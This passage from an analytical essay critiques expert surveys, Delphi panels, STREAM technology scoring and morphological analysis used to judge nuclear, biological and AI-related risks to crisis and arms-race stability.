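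Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. His staff had chosen people they considered influential, and people who worry about such weapons are more likely to make a career of studying them. Few who cited the survey repeated his warning. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that had cited it by mid-2023. They judged only 14 to be openly critical, and only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied.

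### What the quiet years can show

None of the four kinds of attack had happened when Booker and colleagues wrote almost twenty years later. They conclude that the respondents predicted poorly, but this is harder to show than it seems.

Suppose the median of 20 per cent for a nuclear attack within ten years was exactly right. The chance of seeing no attack was then 80 per cent. A rival panel that put the risk at 2 per cent would have expected a quiet decade with a probability of 98 per cent. The quiet decade therefore favours the rival, but only slightly:

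0.98 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2

Someone who trusted both panels equally in 2005 should have favoured the rival panel by about 55 to 45 in 2015. If the risk was the same in every decade, the odds would reach 60 to 40 after twenty quiet years and 95 to 5 after about 145.

Taken together, the forecasts test the panel more strictly than any one of them does alone. If the four ten-year medians were right and the attacks were independent, the chance of no attack of any kind was about 33 per cent. It would be higher if the attacks were linked. The panel may have overestimated the risk, or the outcome may have been fairly ordinary luck.

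Years without an attack count much more heavily against extreme forecasts than against moderate ones. At least one respondent was certain of a nuclear attack within five years and was wrong. Booker and colleagues calculate that if the five-year risk were 55 per cent, the chance of four five-year periods in a row without an attack would be only 4 per cent. If the risk were 15 per cent, the chance would be 52 per cent. They write that good predictors should mostly have answered 10 per cent or less, but that conclusion is too strong, because even at a 15 per cent risk the outcome was about as likely as not. The respondents had also forecast only the first five or ten of those 20 years.

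A smaller correction seems about right. In an illustrative calculation, Booker and colleagues use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to combine the survey's answers with the absence of attacks. This lowers the mean probability of a nuclear attack within ten years from 29.2 to 23.2 per cent.

The longer historical record doesn't settle the matter. Booker notes in *Elicited Expert Knowledge* that two scholars of nuclear strategy disagree about it, with Kenneth Waltz seeing successful deterrence and Scott Sagan seeing a system prone to failure. We would learn more from knowing how close past crises came to war than from another uneventful year, but judging that also takes experts, and they disagree.

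### Biological weapons: a Delphi without agreement

Lugar's respondents never had to answer each other. Feedback might have narrowed their differences, but a later Delphi on a related subject gives some reason to doubt it. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) ran that study, *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, to inform an official review of biological research that might help somebody make a weapon. They argued that weighing the security risks of such research first required judging how likely biological weapons were to threaten national security and how open legitimate research was to misuse.

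The Delphi rounds did not bring the experts to agreement on the threat. Dalkey's students had readily converged when guessing almanac figures, perhaps because most had little reason to prefer their own guess. A specialist who has spent years studying what terrorists or governments intend has more reason to defend their own estimate, and the median of the other answers gives no reason to abandon it. The disagreement was itself useful to the officials, because a cost-benefit analysis built on a single middle estimate would have given a precise answer to a question on which the specialists were divided.

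The same team later ran a Delphi on the American government's research into biological threats. Watson, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government*, found support for continuing this research under review and oversight, but concluded that there needed to be more discussion of where to draw the "red line" beyond which nobody should do such work.

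### The 2024 study of nuclear catastrophe

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report what they call the largest systematic survey of specialists on nuclear risk. They worked at the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. They interviewed senior specialists to find the disagreements worth asking about, then ran two surveys between March and August 2024. Their main question was how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

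| Group | People | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts' median is five times that of the superforecasters, and the two groups differ even more on AI. The experts also disagree greatly among themselves, with a quarter putting the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 18.5 per cent or more.

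These figures are far lower than Lugar's. His 20 per cent over ten years is about 2.2 per cent a year, while 5 per cent by 2045 is about 0.25 per cent a year. Most of the difference could come from the questions, since one terrorist bomb would have counted in Lugar's survey but would probably not kill the 10 million people needed to count here.

Most participants came from the United States, Western Europe or South Asia, and very few from East Asia or Eastern Europe. This imbalance matters more than it would on a panel about ice sheets, because crisis stability depends partly on what leaders in Moscow, Beijing and Pyongyang would believe, and few panel members had direct experience of those countries.

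#### Testing forecasters before 2045

Nobody can score the main forecast for decades, so Williams and colleagues also asked participants to predict the experts' median answers, which they call reciprocal scoring. Earlier research suggests that people who predict a group's forecasts well also tend to forecast events well, though the evidence is limited and may not extend to distant events.

The effect of weighting experts by performance would depend heavily on the test used. Experts in the worst third at predicting the group's view of catastrophe put its risk at a median of 25 per cent, compared with 2 per cent in the best third. Giving more weight to those who did well on this test would therefore lower the panel's estimate. But experts who were better at predicting the group's answers on events before 2030 generally gave higher estimates of catastrophe, so using that test would raise it.

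The first result may also arise simply because people tend to assume that others think as they do. An expert with an unusually high estimate is therefore likely to overestimate what the others will say, and would be given less weight for holding a minority view, whether or not it was right.

#### Events that would change the forecast

The first survey asked about events that might happen before 2030 and how knowing that each had happened would change the forecast for 2045. Cross-impact analysis is based on this kind of conditional question. In the table, experts' medians come first and superforecasters' second.

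| Event before 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test | 1% and 0.5% | 4 and 6.7 |
| Fighting between Russia and the US that kills over 500 in a year | 5% and 1.8% | 3.1 and 2.8 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% and 19% | 2.3 and 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% and 30% | 1.5 and 1.2 |
| Accidental nuclear detonation | 1% and 0.05% | 1 and 1 |

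Participants may disagree even when the multiplier is 1. After an accidental detonation, about half the experts would raise their forecast, while roughly 15 per cent of participants would lower theirs because the accident might frighten governments into taking more care.

The median participant also saw no change in risk if missile submarines became easier to detect. Schelling's account of crisis stability suggests the risk would rise, because an enemy that can find submarines can destroy them in a first strike. Participants may have doubted that detection would improve enough to matter, or thought that war has other causes. Either way, an expert could rate a technology as bad for crisis stability without changing their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, so a panel on AI would have to ask about both.

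Some of these medians fit together badly. If an invasion of Taiwan is 25 per cent likely and multiplies the risk by 2.3, the multiplier *x* without an invasion must satisfy:

(0.25 × 2.3) + (0.75 × *x*) = 1

This gives *x* = 0.57, so learning that no invasion would happen should cut the risk by 43 per cent. Yet when experts divided the risk of a future catastrophe among possible conflicts, the median share for one between China and the United States was only 10 to 15 per cent. An invasion might be a sign of a more dangerous world in general, which would explain some of the gap. But only 36 experts supplied the multiplier, and an analyst who put such medians into a cross-impact matrix would be combining them into a set of views that no single expert holds.

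Some individuals also contradicted themselves by giving a risk of catastrophe that was lower than their overall estimate both if an event happened and if it didn't, which is impossible. Williams and colleagues dropped fewer than 5 per cent of the forecasts for incoherence, but these came from 50 of the 151 participants. Booker expects such errors and advises organisers to ask for odds, rankings or comparisons unless the experts are used to thinking in probabilities. But rankings would have hidden the contradictions without removing them. An automatic check as people typed their answers could have prompted them to reconsider.

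#### How far six policies would lower the risk

The second survey asked how the risk would change if governments adopted particular policies. Under one of these policies, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would jointly develop a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and would agree to a moratorium on using high-risk models there. Experts' medians again come first.

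| Policy | Reduction in risk | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% and 15% | 15% and 10% |
| Reviews by each state of how its weapons might be used by mistake | 20% and 10% | 15% and 7% |
| Joint AI risk assessment and moratorium | 20% and 7% | 20% and 9% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the nuclear test ban | 10% and 5% | 6.5% and 5% |
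| US president loses sole authority to order nuclear use | 10% and 3% | 10% and 4% |
| Treaty to stop producing material for bombs | 9% and 3% | 5% and 5% |
| All six together | 50% and 42% | not asked |

Each reduction is a percentage of the person's own estimate, so it can be a small percentage of an already small number. The median expert thought the AI policy would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the median superforecaster thought it would lower the risk by 0.04. A government deciding how much to spend on the policy would find it more than ten times as valuable if it used the experts' estimate instead of the superforecasters'.

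Experts seem to have thought that the policies overlap. If each removed its share of whatever risk the others left, the experts' medians would leave this much:

0.75 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.91 = 0.35

That is a reduction of 65 per cent, but the median expert expected only 50 per cent. The benefits plausibly overlap, since a hotline and a review of false alarms could each prevent the same accidental war. Adding up the benefits of separate AI policies would ignore this kind of overlap, which these experts took into account.

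Eight per cent of experts and 11 per cent of superforecasters expected the change to presidential authority to increase the risk, mainly by slowing decisions or weakening deterrence. Nobody expected the AI policy to increase the risk, though 22 per cent of experts thought it would make no difference. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list of policies leaned towards restraint, so specialists who believe that stronger arsenals prevent war had few chances to express that view.

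For policies, but not for events, participants had to estimate only what the measure itself would cause and ignore anything its adoption would reveal about relations between states.

The same distinction applies to Future C, with its verified limits on AI. A hypothetical expert puts the chance of an attack on a rival's AI data centres at 5 per cent. The expert would lower this to 1 per cent on learning that Future C had come about, because states that can agree on such limits are unlikely to attack each other. If the limits were in place but relations stayed as they are now, the expert would put the chance at 4 per cent. A government that used the 1 per cent figure to decide whether to negotiate would expect the limits to reduce the risk by four percentage points, when the expert believes they would reduce it by one.

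Panels can make conditional forecasts about AI as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models reached a stated level of performance. A test can measure that performance, so governments can tell when the condition has been met. A panel would need an equally clear test for "one state is far ahead in AI" before it could attach a probability to it.

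### One missile in four futures

*Future-Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy* (Nelson and Kvaratskhelia, 2026), a study from the think tank New America, combined interviews, scenarios and forecasts because numbers alone rarely explain why experts disagree about whether a weapon is stabilising. It examined a nuclear-armed cruise missile that the US Navy plans to put on attack submarines, probably in the mid-2030s.

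The researchers interviewed 18 specialists, using a list of about 50 questions, and grouped the specialists by how similar their answers were. They had expected one group to support the missile and another to oppose it, but found a third whose verdict depended on circumstances. Supporters and opponents accepted many of the same facts. Both thought, for example, that an adversary could not easily tell whether a submarine carried nuclear missiles. Supporters expected this to make the adversary cautious, and one called the missile "stabilizing because it increases escalation risks". Opponents expected the adversary to assume the worst and perhaps strike first.

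Participants in a scenario exercise then considered the missile in four versions of the mid-2030s. Technological change was either steady or disruptive, and other countries saw America's nuclear posture as either defensive or offensive. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia concluded that the missile would be most useful if change was steady and the posture was seen as offensive, although it would still raise the risk of escalation once fighting began. If change was disruptive instead, with the posture still seen as offensive, the missile would tend to be destabilising.

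Each participant worked on only one future, so the differences between futures may partly be differences between groups. The group given disruptive change and a defensive image quickly decided that the missile would be stabilising in peace, crisis and war, and hardly explored other assumptions. It called the missile a central stabilising feature. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia added an alternative reading of that future, and in their final comparison they called the missile's value there marginal, which may be the better judgement. If every participant had rated every future, as the seven invented experts did, it would be easier to separate the effect of the future from that of the group.

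In the last stage, experts gave probabilities for 15 developments by the end of 2035, such as a Chinese attempt to seize Taiwan. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia weighted each development by how much it mattered to each future, then looked for patterns instead of calculating a total. They judged disruptive change with a defensive image the most likely future. The individual forecasts will be easy to check, and they could help planners see which future is approaching. The ranking of the futures is harder to test, because the analysts chose the weights themselves and didn't give each future a probability. They could have asked the experts how likely each future was and compared the answers with their ranking.

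## Scoring military technologies by their effect on nuclear stability

The New America study examined one missile in depth. A foreign ministry with a small arms control staff must instead decide which of a dozen new technologies to worry about first, so it needs a way to compare a laser with a deepfake (a realistic fake video or recording made with AI). Two studies have attempted such comparisons by asking experts the same questions about every technology. Both adapted a method that RAND researchers had designed for agencies that look after roads and bridges.

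### STREAM and the inspection of bridges

The method is called STREAM (Systematic Technology Reconnaissance, Evaluation and Adoption Methodology). In *Expediting Future Technologies for Enhancing Transportation System Performance*, Popper, Kalra and colleagues (2013) wanted to let transport agencies compare technologies of very different kinds and ages in a single exercise. They describe its five steps in the National Academies' *Strategic Issues Facing Transportation, Volume 3* (2013). An agency first states which tasks it wants to improve and how it will measure improvement. It then lists candidate technologies, has specialists score each one and compares the scores. Finally, it decides whether to adopt a technology, influence its development, pay for research or wait.

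The specialists score benefits and barriers separately. In the National Academies example, an agency wants to inspect bridge decks for damage without holding up traffic. Each benefit has a scale from 1 to 4. For traffic, an inspection that closes a lane for more than ten hours scores 1, and one that closes it for less than an hour scores 4.

| Way of inspecting | Finding damage | Keeping traffic moving |
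|---|---|---|
| By eye | 1 | 3 |
| By eye, and by listening to taps on the deck | 2 | 1 |
| Ground-penetrating radar | 3 | 4 |
| Several scanning methods together | 4 | 4 |

The combined scan does at least as well as every alternative on both goals, so an agency can prefer it without deciding how much each goal matters. Choosing between the two traditional methods is harder, and multi-criteria scoring usually does it with an average that weights each score by the importance of its criterion. Inspection by eye alone scores higher unless finding damage gets more than two-thirds of the weight.

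Assessors consider nine possible barriers, such as uncertain performance, slow approval and public opposition. They judge how serious each one is and combine these judgments into a single score from 1 to 4 for the chance of successful adoption. They score cost separately because an expensive technology may still be the best one to buy, whereas an extra barrier always lowers the chance of success.

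Popper and colleagues did not want a formula to make the decision automatically. They also advised agencies to keep the full range of informed opinion until the comparison, because settling on one view too early would waste information. They called STREAM "a work in progress". Nuclear crises are a hard test for it because nothing in them can be measured as easily as how long a traffic lane is closed.

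### Ten technologies in a British crisis

In *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, a study for King's College London, Favaro (2021) applied STREAM to crisis stability. In January and February 2021, 61 experts each scored some of ten technologies. Of these experts, 58 per cent came from policy and the rest from science and technology. Favaro asked them to score only the technologies they knew well. They chose 3.8 each on average, which gives about 23 assessors per technology.

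Eight of the fourteen questions on each technology concerned its effect on a crisis between the United Kingdom and another nuclear-armed state, for example whether it could deliver a disarming first strike, shorten the time for decisions or spread false information. The other six concerned its current maturity in Britain and the budgetary, human, regulatory, ethical and technical barriers to using it there.

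Favaro reversed some answers so that a high impact score always meant more danger of escalation. Favaro then dropped four questions, mostly follow-ups on first strikes, and averaged the remaining five on impact and five on barriers with equal weight. An algorithm grouped technologies with similar answers, and seven of the experts helped interpret the groups.

| Group | Technology | Impact | Feasibility |
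|---|---|---|---|
| Distort | Satellite jamming and spoofing | 3.75 | 3.68 |
| Distort | Deepfakes | 3.71 | 3.62 |
| Compress | Weapons that destroy satellites | 3.84 | 2.68 |
| Compress | Hypersonic missiles | 3.73 | 3.30 |
| Compress | AI-powered cyber operations | 3.69 | 3.05 |
| Compress | Spacecraft that approach other satellites | 3.58 | 3.29 |
| Compress | Robot swarms | 3.20 | 3.23 |
| Thwart | Lasers and other directed-energy weapons | 2.83 | 3.41 |
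| Illuminate | AI for intelligence and surveillance | 2.75 | 3.74 |
| Illuminate | Small surveillance satellites | 2.44 | 4.29 |

"Distort" technologies corrupt the information that leaders rely on, and "compress" technologies leave them less time. "Thwart" technologies could blunt a nuclear attack, and "illuminate" technologies give leaders a better picture of events.

Favaro considers the "distort" group the most worrying because it combines high impact with high feasibility. But the five highest impact scores lie within 0.15 points of each other, and three of them are for technologies in the "compress" group. Jamming and deepfakes stand out because of their feasibility, which the experts judged only for Britain. Deepfakes would be dangerous in a crisis mainly because an adversary might use them. Favaro acknowledges that the study did not cover adversaries' barriers or countermeasures,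 but suggests that private firms can probably do elsewhere what they can do in Britain.

The low impact scores are also hard to interpret. *Emerging technologies and nuclear stability* (Favaro, 2021) treats the "illuminate" group as an opportunity to strengthen crisis stability, so a low score there stands for a benefit. Yet a technology with no effect would also get the lowest score on a question such as how far it could spread false information, while it would presumably score in the middle on whether it would strengthen or erode nuclear command systems. When both kinds of question are averaged together, no score clearly means "no effect".

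Equal weights may not have given each question equal influence. Favaro scored yes-or-no answers from 0 to 1 and most others from 1 to 5. If those scores were averaged unchanged, the yes-or-no question about a disarming first strike could shift the average only a quarter as much as a question scored from 1 to 5, although few things matter more to crisis stability.

Favaro had good reason to group the technologies instead of ranking them by average score. Groups let policymakers decide which kind of effect on a crisis concerns them most, which a ranking would hide. The statistical check on the groups is less convincing. Favaro found that technologies in different groups always had significantly different scores, but the algorithm had used those scores to form the groups. Such differences can appear even when there are no natural groups, just as dividing any class into tall and short pupils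 produces a significant difference in height.

### The Hamburg study and four uses of AI

Later in 2021, Hamburg researchers Favaro, Renic and Kühn gave 30 experts a much longer questionnaire for *Negative Multiplicity* (2022). It had 54 questions about each of twelve technologies, four of them military uses of AI. Fifteen questions covered how mature the technology was in the United States, Russia and China, how mature it would be by 2030 and 2040, and what was driving or delaying it. For the other 39, the experts rated its impact from 0 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very high extent").

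The impact questions covered three axes. Two were arms race stability and crisis stability between the United States and each of its two nuclear rivals. The third was humanitarian principles, meaning the moral and legal rules that protect civilians and limit suffering in war. There was no separate axis for domestic stability.

Most impact questions came in opposite pairs. For example, experts gave one score for how much a technology could increase the time for decisions and another for how much it could reduce it. Separate scores record both possibilities, since a technology may do either depending on its use. Favaro and colleagues then compared the average strengthening and weakening scores on each axis.

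| Use of AI | Arms race stability | Crisis stability | Humanitarian principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and surveillance | Strengthens | Strengthens | Weakens |
| Weapons | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Cyber operations | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Information warfare | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |

The experts thought that AI for command and surveillance could give leaders a clearer view of a crisis and make accidental escalation less likely. But they warned that operators might accept a machine's errors uncritically, and that faster analysis might create pressure to use weapons before losing them. This was the most neutral of the twelve technologies, and its scores for strengthening stability were only slightly higher than those for weakening it.

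The experts' comments do not fit the arms race result well. The experts expected Russia and China to intensify competition by trying to catch up with the United States in this field. But they also thought such systems might improve the monitoring of arms control agreements, and several of the questions concerned agreements and monitoring. The score may therefore reflect hopes for better monitoring more than an expectation that states would want fewer weapons.

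The experts feared that AI-enabled drone swarms and long-range munitions could help destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, command links or leaders in a first strike. Some replied that the same weapons would help America's smaller allies deter an attack. Humanitarian worries included faulty targeting data and the loss of human control. Experts also noted that a country may go to war more readily if it risks fewer of its own soldiers.

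AI for cyber operations could find and repair weaknesses in nuclear command systems, but it could also be used to attack them. The experts expected more complex and destructive covert operations, which might spread to hospitals and power grids. Favaro and colleagues had defined arms race stability in terms of nuclear forces, but several of the experts' comments concern a "cyber arms race", so some experts were evidently rating a broader concept.

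On information warfare, the experts doubted that a fake video could cause a nuclear launch by itself, because several checks would have to fail. They thought it easier to influence officials near the chain of command than to break into the command system. They also feared that AI would polarise societies and weaken trust in political processes, especially in democracies. This danger to domestic stability appears only in the comments.

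All twelve technologies weakened at least one axis, and six weakened all three. The labels can be misleading where the scores are small. For example, synthetic biology, which could produce new pathogens, is labeled as *strengthening* crisis stability. Perhaps the experts thought it had little to do with a nuclear crisis, in which case a tiny difference between two low averages would have decided the label.

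The experts answered in autumn 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and a year before ChatGPT, so their ratings do not cover the AI agents of late 2026. A new panel might well rate AI the same way, but that is not a safe assumption, especially for cyber operations.

### Who answered, and what happened to the gaps

The Hamburg study was not a full Delphi, because the experts scored only once. Afterwards, the organisers held four debriefs, each with fewer than ten experts, to present early results and collect comments. Using a single round avoided the pull towards the median that Dalkey had found, but it gave experts who had misread a question no chance to change their scores.

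All 30 experts came from Western Europe or North America, and the organisers found them through professional networks. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge this problem and observe that many effects the experts counted as positive worked by strengthening the United States or its allies. They defend the panel by citing its specialist knowledge, and call the study a first step that others should extend to Russian and Chinese views. As in the 2024 nuclear survey, the gap matters for crisis stability because American surveillance that reassures Washington could alarm Beijing.

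The experts could skip technologies they didn't feel confident about and questions they thought irrelevant. Thirty complete sets of answers would have contained 17,280 scores, but the survey produced about 8,000, which works out to roughly 14 experts per technology. Favaro and colleagues filled in the missing values but didn't explain how.

The way skipped answers are filled in can change a technology's score a great deal. Suppose that, of ten experts, four give a technology a 3 on one question and six skip it as irrelevant. Filling the gaps with the average of the other answers leaves the score at 3. Filling them with zeros, which is arguably what "irrelevant" means, lowers it to 1.2. Letting people skip questions was sensible, since a forced guess is worth little, but the organisers could have asked them to mark whether they skipped a question because they didn't know the answer or because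 it didn't apply.

Favaro and colleagues defend their approach more broadly by saying they set out to record what experts believe, including their biases, because public data on these technologies are rare. They say the results show perceptions, not objective reality. Yet they also claim to find evidence of an ongoing arms race, partly because the experts expected the three countries to develop these technologies at a similar pace. That inference is weak. The readiness scale stops at 9, and the experts expected all twelve technologies to be usable on the battlefield in all three countries by 2040, so their forecasts would have been similar whether or not the countries were racing. The researchers also suspect that naming 2040 in the question may have influenced the answers.

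### How the questionnaire set the weights

Seven of the 39 impact questions were not paired with an opposite question. Three, on arms races, covered how far a technology could give the United States an advantage over Russia, give it an advantage over China, or affect American military spending. Two, on crises, covered a disarming first strike and changes to a decision-maker's physical, mental or emotional abilities. The other two, on the humanitarian axis, covered challenges to existing treaties and inhumane harm to soldiers.

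Somebody has to decide whether a high score is good or bad before such answers can count towards a balance. A disarming first strike is clearly bad for crisis stability. An American advantage might deter a war, or it might frighten a rival into building more missiles. A drug that keeps an exhausted president alert might help. Favaro and colleagues do not explain how they classified these seven questions.

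The arms race axis, with four pairs and three unpaired questions, shows what is at stake. Imagine a technology that scores 2 on both sides of every pair and 4 on the three others. If the unpaired questions all count as weakening, the weakening average is:

((4 × 2) + (3 × 4)) ÷ 7 ≈ 2.9

The strengthening average is 2. The technology would appear to weaken arms race stability, although the experts saw it as exactly balanced wherever they could express both views. Recalculating the labels without the unpaired questions would have shown whether any of them changed.

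The number of questions on each axis can also act as a weight. Of the 39 impact questions, 18 concerned humanitarian principles, 11 arms races and 10 crises. This imbalance does no harm when each axis has its own average. But a calculation that treats all 39 questions alike gives humanitarian principles 46 per cent of the weight and crisis stability only 26 per cent, although nobody decided that the legal protection of civilians should count for almost twice as much as avoiding nuclear first use.

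Favaro and colleagues say they took care to make the questions comprehensive and statistically independent, so that nothing would count twice. But the quality of information in a crisis and leaders' awareness of the situation are closely related to each other, as are several of the rules that protect civilians. Favaro had already conceded in the King's study that such independence is very difficult to guarantee.

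### Twelve technologies in five clusters

Both studies used k-means clustering, an algorithm that treats the questions alike. The analyst first chooses the number of clusters, *k*. The computer picks *k* starting centres at random and assigns each technology to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its technologies, and repeats the assignment and the move until the clusters stop changing.

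"Nearest" depends on all the scores together. If *x*ₖ and *y*ₖ are the scores of two technologies on question *k*, the usual squared distance between them is:

*d*² = Σ (*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ)², summed over every question *k*

The Hamburg analysis used 48 scores per technology, apparently the 39 on impact and 9 on readiness. If two technologies differ by one point on every score, the squared distance between them, *d*², is 48. Humanitarian questions contribute 18 of that, crisis questions 10, and readiness 9, although readiness isn't an effect on stability.

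The algorithm produced five clusters:

- AI for information warfare, anti-satellite weapons, directed-energy weapons and hypersonic missiles
- AI for cyber operations, for weapons, and for command and surveillance
- physical and cognitive human enhancement
- two military uses of quantum technology
- synthetic biology

Favaro and colleagues conclude from this that technologies with similar effects need not be technically similar. They argue that governments should therefore consider controls on effects as well as on single technologies. The argument may be right, but the clusters offer it only limited support. Four of the five clusters each contain technologies of one kind. The fifth contains three weapons that already shared a category in the researchers' original list, plus AI for information warfare, which is the only technology that joined a group from another category.

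The AI cluster, by contrast, combines one technology that the experts thought would strengthen both kinds of stability with two that they thought would weaken both. An official who treated the cluster as a single risk would miss the study's most useful finding about AI, that its effect depends on what armed forces use it for.

Twelve points are also very few for 48 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grows, the distances between points tend to become more alike, which makes "nearest" less meaningful. Favaro and colleagues checked for this problem and found that the distribution of distances between their technologies had two distinct peaks, as one would expect if some pairs were close and others far apart.

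They also calculated a silhouette score, which compares each technology's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the next nearest one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means the technology lies on the border between two clusters. Their score was below 0.5, which they considered reasonable, though they noted that there is no universal threshold. These checks suggest that the scores have some structure, but they do not show that a slightly different questionnaire would produce the same five clusters. The researchers could have tested that by giving the three axes equal weight and rerunning the algorithm.

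The King's and Hamburg results can be compared roughly. In both studies, AI for surveillance looked helpful or relatively harmless, while deceptive media and anti-satellite weapons looked dangerous. The studies differed on directed-energy weapons, which had the third-lowest impact of ten technologies in the King's study but were among the four most likely to destabilise a crisis in the Hamburg study.

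The devices had not changed in the months between the surveys, so changes in the technology don't explain differences in the scores. Experts will score a laser differently depending on whether the questions make them think of shooting down incoming missiles or blinding the satellites that warn of them. The two studies also imagined different crises, one involving Britain and the other the United States. Where the studies agree, that is some evidence, but weaker than agreement between two independent teams, because they shared a lead researcher and much of their method.

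### Choosing the weights openly

Suppose a new panel agrees on these ratings for the three futures, using the earlier scale from −5 (worst) to +5 (best). In Future A, one developer or state is far ahead; in Future B, several rivals are near parity; and in Future C, there are verified limits.

| Future | Crisis | Arms race | Domestic | Equal weights | Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
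| A | −1 | +2 | −3 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| B | −2 | −4 | +1 | −1.7 | −0.6 |
| C | +2 | +3 | −2 | +1.0 | −0.2 |

With equal weights, the order from best to worst is C, A, B. If domestic stability gets 60 per cent of the weight and the other two criteria get 20 per cent each, the order is C, B, A. Analysts call this a rank reversal. The change comes only from the weights, because the experts' ratings and the facts about the futures are the same in both cases.

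An organiser can work out where the reversals occur. Let *w* be the weight on domestic stability, with the remainder split equally between the other two. The totals are then:

A = 0.5 − 3.5*w*

B = −3 + 4*w*

C = 2.5 − 4.5*w*

B overtakes A when *w* passes 0.47 and overtakes C when it passes 0.65. A minister might struggle to say whether domestic order deserves exactly 60 per cent of the weight, but could probably say whether it matters much more than nuclear crises and arms races combined. A more exact answer is needed only if the rough one leaves *w* close to 0.47 or 0.65.

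No weights can put A ahead of C, because C rates higher on all three criteria. As with the combined scan for bridges, it helps to look for such cases before debating weights, because people with different priorities can agree on these conclusions.

### What averaging assumes

Ratings like these are ordinal, meaning they rank answers without fixing the size of the steps between them. Averaging them treats all the steps as equal.

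Averaging scores can hide large differences, as bridge inspections show. An inspection that closes a lane for 30 hours scores 1 for traffic, and one that closes it for half an hour scores 4. Inspections that close it for six hours and four hours score 2 and 3. Both pairs average 2.5, but drivers face 30.5 hours of closures with the first pair and ten with the second. The agency can go back to the hours for bridges, but a rating like "to a high extent" has no underlying measurement to go back to.

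In a footnote to the King's study, Favaro cites an argument that researchers may apply a standard test for differences between averages to ordinal answers. That argument concerns whether a difference could be due to chance. It doesn't show that a technology with an impact score of 3.8 is worse than one with 3.7 by an amount a government could use.

A sensitivity check can answer part of the objection. The organiser changes the values attached to the ratings, keeping them in the same order, and sees whether the ranking of the futures changes. With equal weights, the order C, A, B stays the same under any such change, as long as the same values apply to all three kinds of stability. Sorted from worst to best, A's ratings are −3, −1 and +2, and B's are −4, −2 and +1. Each of A's ratings is higher than its counterpart in B, so A always scores higher. C beats both for the same reason.

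The result is much more fragile under the other set of weights. If a rating of +1 is really worth 1.9, almost as much as +2, B's total rises from −0.6 to about −0.1 and B moves ahead of C. An organiser who found this should report that B and C are too close to rank.

The check works less well if the scales differ between criteria. A domestic rating of −3 might stand for civil war, while −3 for arms races stands for a costly build-up. If the organiser therefore counts A's domestic rating as −8, A falls behind B even with equal weights. Stretching one scale has the same effect as giving its criterion more weight, so it becomes hard to separate the experts' understanding of the numbers from the minister's priorities.

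Changing the values for the whole panel doesn't help either when one expert's −3 is another's −1. STREAM's bridge scales avoid much of this problem because each score corresponds to something an inspector can observe. Organisers could define stability scores in the same way before the rating begins. On the domestic scale, for example, −3 might mean that a government loses control of a major city for a month, and −5 that it falls to a coup.

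## A map of AI futures built from 14 dimensions

The King's and Hamburg experts rated each technology by itself, but the danger of an AI future depends on which conditions occur together. Morphological analysis lists the possible combinations and removes the contradictory ones. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, all then at the US National Intelligence University, applied a version of it to advanced AI in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They added a survey on how likely each condition was and how much it would affect society and security.

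### Removing contradictions pair by pair

Analysts start by dividing a problem into dimensions and listing the possible conditions of each. A scenario takes one condition from every dimension.

There are usually too many scenarios to examine one by one, so analysts check pairs of conditions instead. If two conditions cannot exist together, they discard every scenario that contains both. Ritchey (2022) estimates in *General Morphological Analysis* that this can remove 90 or even 99 per cent of the scenarios.

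Some pairs are logically contradictory. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes a Swedish study of bomb shelters in which one condition was to build only in the largest cities and another was to give everyone the same quality of shelter. Other pairs conflict with experience. A disaster plan can't pair earthquakes with prevention, because nobody yet knows how to prevent them. Analysts may also reject a pair because they consider it bad policy or morally wrong. That makes sense in policy design, but it is dangerous in a study of risk, because the futures people find unacceptable are often the ones a government most needs to prepare for.

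The three descriptors used earlier for Futures A, B and C (who leads, relations between countries, and decision time) make eight combinations and 12 pairs of values. If the invented panel rejects only the pairing of a treaty with short decision times, two combinations drop out and six remain, including all three futures.

Cross-impact balance rejected Future B, but the consistency check keeps it because near parity and rivalry can exist together, even if one tends to wear away the other. *Polyscene* (2026) draws the same contrast between the two methods. The consistency check's longer list of futures is safer for anyone worried about war, but it doesn't show which futures would soon turn into others.

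The result also depends on how strict the check is. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of what our technology might one day look like from a distance, scores pairs from 0 for no consistency to 3 for high consistency. It keeps only pairs that score 2 or 3, which removed eight of 20 pairs and left three scenarios. But a pair with "low consistency" is still possible, and some disasters happen because two things that rarely occur together do.

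As with probabilities, a set can be inconsistent even when every pair in it is consistent. For example, a government might be able to afford any two of three weapons programmes but not all three.

### Fourteen dimensions and two questions

The 14 dimensions in the 2022 study include how fast AI improves, who develops it, how countries compete and how strong international governance is. Each has three or four possible conditions. In a "fast takeoff", for example, an AI system with roughly human abilities improves itself into a superintelligence within minutes, hours or days.

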